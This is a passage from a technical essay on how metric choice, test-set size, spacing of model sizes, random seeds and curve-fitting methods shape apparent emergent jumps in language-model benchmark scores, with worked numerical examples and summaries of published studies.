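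Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five errors but barely changes exact match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and increases exact match from 3% to 35%.

In this model, longer answers delay the climb without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The climb looks sudden because the score stays flat for so long before it. With α at −0.5, an answer ten times as long needs a language model 100 times as large to reach the same score. In the first row of the table, a one-token answer scores 50%, while a ten-token answer still scores 0.1%.

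GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums fit this account. If each answer has three digits, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 43% and 93%, or losses of 0.84 and 0.074. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about −0.93 and predicts that a model with 6 billion parameters gets 0.6% of the sums right. Models below that size scored under 1%, so one smooth curve fits all the figures.

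This is a weak test, since two of the figures were used to fit the curve. The metric may explain the shape of GPT-3's curve, but it doesn't explain how quickly the models got better at digits. Between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the loss per digit fell by a factor of 11. With an exponent of −0.1, as in the earlier example of a loss curve, it would have fallen by only 23%.

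### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice scoring creates steps in a different way. The model gives each option a probability, and the usual metric is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options, and one of the wrong ones is tempting. The model splits the probability it doesn't give the correct option, with half going to the tempting option and a quarter to each of the other two. The correct option becomes the most likely one when its probability passes 1/3. The table compares the usual score with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). A lower Brier score is better.

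| Correct option | Tempting option | Brier score | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1 |

However, this is a step on one question, and a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands. If the steps occur at widely different scales, the average rises gradually. For the benchmark to jump, many of them have to occur at nearly the same scale, which is more likely if the questions share an obstacle. On MMLU the obstacle may be the answer format, which every question uses. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) links the jump there to models learning to answer in that format.

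### The three tests of 2023

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

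The second test covered BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 preferred metrics. If emergent abilities are properties of the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. At most 5 of the 39 showed sudden improvement, as measured by an automatic score. Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

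That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. If BIG-Bench scored 90% of its tasks with those two metrics, about 90% of emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. The researchers made a more direct comparison with LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

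For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply at a particular network size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when the metric required every image in a short sequence to be classified correctly.

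The image experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and states that language models may still have real ones. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were not available for testing, so the paper did not test Gopher's jump on MMLU.

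### What a continuous metric leaves unpredictable

The argument that a metric can create an apparent jump is now standard. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) lists nonlinear scoring as one way apparent emergent abilities can arise. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that compared models trained on 25 text collections. Metrics based on the probability of the right answer made five benchmarks, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval, over 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target model's compute.

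Later work corrected one part of the 2023 paper, which had treated the Brier score as a way to remove jumps on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after the next stage, which divides the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options. Converting to the Brier score changed the share little, and converting to accuracy lowered it further.

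Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It is right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. Among cases where the correct answer had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude.

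The log-probability of the correct answer alone is much easier to forecast, but it can improve without the model getting better at choosing. For example, a model that learns to reply with a letter from A to D raises the probability of all four letters. A metric can therefore be easy to predict because it leaves out the comparison between answers that the task requires.

### Jumps and kinks that survive

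In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On each of 12 benchmarks, models of different sizes but equal loss scored about the same.

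On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both still changed at that loss.

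The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues say this doesn't count as learning the task. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each of the four options 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

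They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If BIG-Bench divides the Brier score by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks that the 2023 paper plotted. Only the largest model beat those scores. The smooth curves might then show smaller models becoming less overconfident, while the ability appeared only in the largest one.

This is a good objection to the LaMDA result, but the evidence for a threshold at 2.2 is more limited than it first appears:

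- The scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so in MMLU and C-Eval the change is a kink and not a jump.
- The researchers scored GSM8K only by exact match on the final answer. A model has to get a chain of steps right to reach that answer, so the p^L argument could still explain the flat stretch.
- The value 2.2 belongs to one tokenizer and one mixture of text, as Du and colleagues point out. Another developer's models could have the same ability at a different loss.
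- They could not check the threshold on other public models. The largest Pythia model never beat guessing on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate versions of LLaMA.

In a small synthetic study, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), loss was a better, though imperfect, predictor than the amount of training of when models learned a skill. Models of several sizes learned to recall sequences they had seen earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but in one version of the task all the sizes learned it at a loss of about 0.065. In another version, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

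Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of jump that survives a change of metric. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. To check whether the exact-match metric caused this split, they replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure varies continuously, and it suits the task because one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong. The runs still fell into two groups under the new metric.

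They repeated the check on MMLU with a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on text that was 10% MMLU questions. The loss on the answers still fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Loss is continuous, so a pass mark in the metric can't have produced the gap. However, the copies shared nearly all their pretrained parameters, so this is evidence about relearning a skill more than about learning it from scratch.

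### Averages that create or hide a threshold

The flat stretch on MMLU could come from averaging. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on its 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability. Below the threshold, larger models did worse on the hardest questions, while scores on the easiest ones rose and then fell. These trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the average nearly flat. The average began rising sharply when scores on the easy questions started improving again, and by then the hard ones were improving too.

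For example, suppose the average probability of the right answer falls from 40% to 34% on easy questions and rises from 15% to 21% on hard ones. The overall average stays at 27.5%, so a reader of the usual graph would see no change. If both groups then gain 6 points with each increase in scale, the overall average will bend upward.

One of the hard questions shows why a larger model might do worse. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave only 18% probability to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", a mistake that requires knowing some physics, because that answer would be right if the question asked where heat does flow.

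Part of the pattern might come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They measured difficulty by averaging over all the models below the threshold. Models in the middle of that range probably resemble the average most closely, so they would tend to do best on the questions labelled easy and worst on those labelled hard, even without another cause. Sorting the questions with a separate set of models would show whether the sorting contributes to the pattern.

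Averaging can also hide thresholds. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and models in a family always fail each question below a certain scale and always pass it above that scale. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis over a hundredfold range of compute, the average score rises steadily, by 50 points for each tenfold increase. A smooth benchmark curve is therefore no evidence that the skills it measures improved smoothly.

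### When the smooth metric misleads

A metric that gives partial credit can make a real change look like ordinary progress. Suppose a model adds each column of a four-digit sum correctly but never carries. With random digits, it gets about 64% of the last four digits right and fewer than one whole sum in ten. If the next larger model has learned to carry, it gets every digit right. A model family with digit accuracies of 30%, 64% and 100% seems to improve steadily, although the last step came from a new procedure. Exact match would have shown that step as a jump from under 10% to 100%.

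The danger is greater when someone picks the smooth metric after seeing the results. BIG-Bench alone offers 39 metrics, so a researcher who wants either a smooth curve or a jump can probably find a metric that produces it. The fair comparison uses a metric derived from the original, such as the probability of the complete correct answer when the original was exact match.

Exact match may also be what users care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the 2023 paper was about predictability and did not argue against using such metrics. If an AI agent has to complete 50 steps without a mistake, raising its reliability on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 8% to 61%. People can forecast this jump if they know it comes from steady progress on each step.

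### Predicting where the jump should fall

If the metric created a jump, it should be possible to predict the jump's location from the smooth curve beneath it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) turns this into a falsifiable test. The evaluator scores the same models with the original metric and a continuous one, then fits the continuous curve using only the models below the jump. From that fit, the evaluator calculates the scale at which the original score should cross its threshold and compares the prediction with the observed result. A break in the continuous curve would count as evidence of a real discontinuity.

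Their formula for the crossing scale assumes that the chance of error falls as a/λ^b, where λ is the scale and a and b are positive constants. A model then reaches a success rate τ at

λ = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/b)

With a = 1, b = 1 and τ = 0.9, the crossing comes at λ = 10. The success rate rises only from 88.9% to 90% between λ = 9 and λ = 10, but a pass-or-fail score goes from 0 to 1. If an answer has k parts that must all be right, ka replaces a, so ten parts move the crossing from 10 to about 100 (the exact figure is 96).

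The same method works with loss. Suppose three models, trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, take a test with ten-token answers.

| Training operations | Loss per token | Exact match | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.693 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10²² | 0.347 | 3% | measured |
| 10²³ | 0.173 | 18% | measured |
| 10²⁴ | 0.087 | 42% | forecast |
| 10²⁵ | 0.043 | 65% | forecast |

The loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute, and exact match reaches 50% when the loss per token is 0.069, so the forecast crossing is at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the loss could instead fall by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, the crossing could come anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhao and Ren point out that errors in the exponent matter more the further a forecast extends beyond the measured models, so a jump far above the largest of them is a poor test.

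Now suppose the model with 10²⁴ operations scores 90%. Its loss per token would have to be about 0.011, an eighth of the forecast. The metric can't explain that gap, because the calculation already accounts for the metric. The loss itself fell further than forecast, for example because the training data changed or the model learned something different.

In practice, the test works best in this order:

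1. Choose the continuous metric and the crossing threshold before looking at the larger models, and work out what guessing would score on both metrics.
2. For exact match, calculate the probability of the whole right answer for each question, then average over the questions. This avoids the assumption of independent errors. If a model gets 90% of its ten-token answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, p is 0.9 but exact match is 90%, not the 35% that p^L gives.
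3. Where many different outputs would be correct, as with a computer program, let the model try each question many times and record how often it succeeds. A method called PassUntil does this, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that it makes success rates on individual questions predictable from small models.
4. Plot easy and hard questions separately as well as together.
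5. Fit the curve to the smaller models, publish the predicted crossing with its range, and only then score the larger ones.

Published attempts have not yet met this standard. Alpay and Alakkad tried their idea on nine models from five laboratories. On one set of six questions with two-part answers, eight models got no answer fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all six. On partial credit, the eight models scored 0, 0.5 or 1 out of 6 and Qwen3 14B scored 6, so that score jumps as well, although the paper describes it as rising gradually. Because the models come from different families, there is also no common scale on which to predict a crossing. Alpay and Alakkad call the trial deliberately small and don't offer it as proof of their theory.

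Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, averaged the two curves, and converted the result to accuracy. On an arithmetic task, a set of questions about Persian, and MMLU, this forecast the rise in accuracy better than the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy. On MMLU and arithmetic, even their continuous score, which gives partial credit, rose sharply past the threshold, so partial credit alone would not have removed the jump.

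But they located the threshold by eye on the full accuracy curve and chose the shapes of the two fitted curves to match patterns they had already seen. Someone working before the larger models existed would not have known where to stop fitting or which shapes to use.

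## Checking test-set size, scale spacing and random seeds

A jump that remains under a different metric can still result from too little data. The problem is worst for the smallest models in a family, because a model that rarely succeeds can score zero on a short test, just like one that never succeeds.

### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose a model solves 0.4% of a certain kind of problem. On a test of 100 such problems, its chance of scoring zero is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. If a model ten times as large solves 4%, its chance of scoring zero is under 2%. A graph of the two scores would probably show a sudden rise from zero, even though the success rate may have been growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in model size.

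| True success rate | Chance of zero on 100 problems | On 1,000 | On 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.4% | 67% | 2% | almost none |
| 4% | 2% | almost none | almost none |

The same arithmetic gives the highest success rate consistent with a score of zero. A model with success rate p fails all n problems with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form as −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. Zero out of 100 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with giving this warning in 1983 about risks that nobody has yet seen materialise.

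The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when p is zero, which hides the problem. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that on simulated benchmarks with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which after n failures in n attempts runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 100 attempts, the upper limit is 3.7%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval, for AI agents that evaluators run only a few times on each task. After three failures in three attempts, the Wilson upper limit is 56%.

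Small tests are common. Bowyer and colleagues mention the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and MLE Bench, with 75. Large collections of tests have the same weakness when researchers report jumps on individual tasks. A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues classed as emergent, has 32 questions. If each had four options, a model would need 13 right answers, or 41%, to score above chance at the 5% significance level. A model with a true accuracy of 35% would fall short 69% of the time. Distinguishing 27% accuracy from 25% with reasonable reliability takes about 3,000 questions.

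### PassUntil

Adding questions is one way to detect rare successes. Another is to let the model try each question many times, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them pass an automatic check, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at a large number such as 100,000.

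They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, keeping the architecture's proportions and the number of tokens per parameter constant. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded at rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with size. By the same power-law argument as for exact match, the success rate should be roughly

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

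where c and α are positive constants. Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest. They did this once for the average over all questions, and once for each question separately.

| Task | Measured | Forecast from average | Forecast by question | Error by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
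| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's abstract quotes the error of 0.05%, the smallest of the four. Some of that accuracy is luck, because when sampling stops after one or two successes, the uncertainty in the estimate for a single question is about as large as the estimate itself. The forecast is also for a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit. Still, researchers often cite Emoji Movie as an emergent ability, and performance on it improved predictably at success rates so low that a model would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

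PassUntil's estimate, r/K, is too high on average when the true rate is low. At a true rate of 0.1%, it averages about 0.7% when r = 1 and 0.2% when r = 2. The alternative (r − 1)/(K − 1) is correct on average, but needs r to be at least 2. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses hide small improvements. Repeated attempts can't replace a larger set of questions. If a rate of 0.4% means that a model always solves one problem in 250 and never solves the others, a test set of 100 problems may include none it can solve, and more attempts won't change the result.

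Repeated sampling didn't make every ability predictable. Hu and colleagues also used eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five tasks, the success rate rose smoothly but faster than it would under the formula, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

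Hu and colleagues call the faster rise "accelerated emergence". They prove that a chain of reasoning steps, each improving according to the formula, would produce a slower rise. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal routes to the answer, and that the route that improves fastest with scale eventually dominates. A curve that assumes two routes fits the data better, but it also has more adjustable constants.

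### Gaps between model sizes

Even scores measured without error can mislead if the models are far apart in size. Suppose accuracy is 1/(1 + (30/N)²), where N is the number of parameters in billions. Accuracy then rises smoothly with size, and going from 10% to 90% takes a ninefold increase in parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1% | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% | 92% |

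A researcher with models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would see scores of 0.1%, 10% and 92%, and would probably report a jump. The models in between show a gradual rise. The apparent jump also depends on which sizes happened to be tested. Models of 3, 30 and 300 billion parameters, also spaced tenfold, would have scored 1%, 50% and 99%, which few people would call sudden.

The model families behind the 2022 claims had gaps of this kind. The ratios below are between the largest and next-largest models in each family, based on the sizes that Wei and colleagues list.

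| Family | Parameters (billions) | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 and 175 | 13 | 14 |
| Gopher | 7.1 and 280 | 39 | 43 |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 and 70 | 10 | 66 |
| PaLM | 62 and 540 | 9 | 9 |
| LaMDA | 69 and 137 | 2 | 5 |

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) built its suite of "emergent" BIG-Bench tasks largely from those on which PaLM's score changed little between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then rose at 540 billion. A task with a smooth rise would also qualify, as long as most of the rise came between 62 and 540 billion.

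Testing a grid of model sizes can only put an upper limit on the width of a jump. If accuracy never falls as size increases, and a model of size N₁ scores below 10% while one of size N₂ scores above 90%, the climb from 10% to 90% takes at most a factor of N₂/N₁ in size. GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums, 8% and then 80%, show that the climb from 10% to 80% took at most a factor of 13. The actual factor might have been 10 or 1.1. To claim that an ability arrives within a doubling of size, a researcher needs a failing model and a succeeding one no more than a factor of 2 apart. To show that a climb is gradual, the researcher needs models that score partway up it. Spacing model sizes by a factor of 2.15 (the cube root of 10) guarantees at least three in any tenfold range.

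Copies saved during training can fill the gaps between model sizes without training more models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes tests on saved copies of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. All three had their breakpoints at the same pretraining loss. But a half-trained model is an imperfect substitute for a smaller one. Developers usually reduce the size of parameter updates towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, and a copy saved midway is taken before that reduction.

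### Runs that fall into two groups

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained enough copies of each model to see how much the random seed matters. Their runs on long addition fell into two groups, and still did when scored with a continuous metric.

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with training sequences up to length 30 and a test at length 60 | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 attention heads per layer | 250 |
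| Addition, with training on up to 35 digits and a test at 40 | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 heads per layer | 200 |
| MMLU, relearned after a partial reset | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80, or 20 in some comparisons |
| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

(Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text, and more of them make a layer wider.)

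As the addition models grew, the most common score across seeds jumped from low to high at one size. The share of runs that passed 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change when the models went from two layers to three. Zhao and colleagues could therefore pick one seed whose scores jumped sharply and another whose scores rose in a nearly straight line, for the same task and training data.

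Training only one model at each size can make a gradual rise in the probability of success look like a threshold. Suppose a successful run scores 95%, a failed one scores 5%, and the probability of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many seeds rises evenly from 14% to 86%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump, which could fall in any of the four gaps, and a 41% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as the models get larger.

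The drops in accuracy could be as misleading as the jumps. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider, but the average of the successful runs kept improving, so the dip came from a lower probability of success. In the question task, the correct rule moves the main verb to the front, while a shortcut moves the first verb. A model that follows the rule scores 100% on the test sentences, and one that takes the shortcut scores 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so a single run with an unlucky seed would have suggested that greater depth destroyed the ability.

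When an ability appears during a training run is also partly random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten runs at each of five sizes of the public Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. The probability of the right digit rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. This rise came at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models.

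Results can also differ widely between seeds in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, and most benchmark scores varied greatly even when only the initial parameters differed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example using small add-ons to an existing model. With seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, a difference of 14 out of 1,000 test items, as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, the average error at each of the four training-set sizes was between 3.97% and 4.07%.

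The two groups of runs are real, since a successful run can do something that a failed one can't. But the size at which a single run jumps is not a genuine threshold, because a genuine threshold must recur in new models and this jump happens at a different size with another seed. A claim that the ability "appears at six layers" would therefore be false even if every measurement behind it were accurate.

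Zhao and colleagues also found a better candidate for a genuine threshold at much smaller sizes. On the counting task, no one-layer model managed the longer sequences, however wide it was, although nearly all were perfect on lengths they had trained on. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. The claim is about the whole distribution of runs, so a different seed can't overturn it, and with 200 failures the chance of success is below about 1.5% by the rule of three. However, layers and heads come only in whole numbers, so the data can't show how sharp the change is. The tasks were also toy problems with a known solution. Training hundreds of copies of a frontier model is far too expensive, and it is unknown whether their abilities split in the same way.

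### When the points are different products

This section has so far assumed that the models on a curve differ only in size and seed, but models on published curves often differ in other ways too. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, and its 137-billion-parameter model on 674 billion. A graph against parameters shows a fivefold increase between these models, while the number of training operations increased 24-fold.

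Gains from changes to training can also be mistaken for effects of model size. Wei and colleagues report that following instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but another group later obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, a short extra stage of training with a different objective raised the largest PaLM model's score on Navigate, a BIG-Bench task about following directions, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If the two versions had been separate products released a year apart, the gain might have been attributed to scale.

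The prompt also affects scores. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context when the prompt included one worked example. With several examples, it scored about 55% on the development questions, slightly above chance, but no better than chance on the official test. Comparing a model given one example with another given several would mix the effect of the prompt with that of size.

Newer models tend to have seen more material resembling the benchmarks, which isn't the same as seeing the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, controlled for this by giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Old and new models then followed the same trend on MMLU, and accuracy started to rise at a much smaller scale. Most reported jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric couldn't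 explain.

The experiment with Qwen supports the same conclusion. At a fixed size of half a billion parameters, nearly all the runs scored close to 0% when MMLU questions made up 5% of the retraining text, because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. On MMLU, more practice with the format can have the same effect as more parameters. Anyone who claims that the test needs a particular number of operations therefore has to specify how much practice the models had.

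### Minimum data for a claim of a jump

The numbers below come from the calculations above and apply to a claim that an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete within a doubling of scale. A more modest claim needs less.

| What to collect | Minimum | How a shortfall looks on a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 3/p, where p is the lowest success rate that matters (750 questions for 0.4%); about 3,000 to separate 27% from 25% on four-option questions | A row of exact zeros, or a flat line at the level of guessing, and then a rise |
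| Model sizes | Neighbours no more than a factor of 2 apart around the breakpoint, with at least two sizes on each side | One long, steep line between a low point and a high one, with nothing on it |
| Seeds | Ten at each size near the breakpoint | A clean step that moves with a new seed, or a curve that zigzags |
| Training and prompts | The same data mixture, later training and prompts for every model, and a stated rule for how tokens grow with size | A jump exactly where the model family, release date or number of worked examples changes |

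Using ten seeds per model size is a compromise between certainty and compute. Ten failures leave up to a 26% chance that the next run succeeds, while three leave up to 63%. Testing five sizes then takes at least 50 training runs, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest. A developer with one large run at each size can still report that one model failed and the next succeeded, with an interval for each score, but would need the missing runs to call the difference a jump.

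## Testing whether a curve has a break

If a jump or kink remains after better measurement, the next step is to test whether a curve with a break fits the data better than a smooth one. Extra flexibility always improves a fit, so the comparison has to allow for it. Most of the numerical examples below use ECI because Epoch AI has published both the scores and its own tests on them.

### The competing curves

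Let y be the score and t the date, or the logarithm of scale.

| Curve | Formula | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Line with a kink | y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) | 4 |
| Line with a jump | y = a + bt + d·s | 4 |
| Line with both | y = a + bt + d·s + c·max(0, t − τ) | 5 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

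Here τ is the breakpoint, and s is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. In the rows with a break, c is the change in slope and d is the height of the jump. The last three curves can accelerate without a break, and the hyperbola reaches infinity at date t₀.

### How ECI is built

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones were too hard for early models. ECI combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

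expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 therefore raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

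Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the easy benchmarks with the hard ones. Only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% are included. Epoch AI then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so an assumption about time can't have produced a break.

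The shape of the formula is still a choice. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped formula. Changing the scale smoothly can turn steady progress into gentle acceleration, or the reverse, but it can't create a sharp corner. ECI also reduces each model to one number, which can hide uneven abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall capability predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

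### Why beating a straight line is not enough

A kinked line fits better than a straight one on almost any curve that bends. Suppose an index accelerates smoothly from 4.5 points a year to 18.5 over four years. The best kinked line has slopes of 8 and 15 points a year and removes 94% of the straight line's squared error. It stays within 1.2 points of the true curve, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in most ECI scores.

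On a steadily bending curve with evenly spaced points, the best-fitting breakpoint falls exactly in the middle of the data. If the same acceleration continued for two more years, the breakpoint would move one year later. A real kink would stay at the same date, so refitting the curve as new models come out is a useful test.

Epoch AI's first test compared a kinked line only with a straight one and left smooth exponential growth for later analysis. It used the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. On these points, the total squared error is 237 for the straight line, 138 for the kinked line, and 180 for a quadratic whose slope rises from about 6 points a year to 16. A curve with no break therefore achieves more than half of the kinked line's reduction in error, and only the remaining reduction can support the claim that the bend is sharp.

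### Correcting for the choice of breakpoint

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much a break improves the fit. For n points with normally distributed errors, it is

n × ln(squared error without the break / squared error with it)

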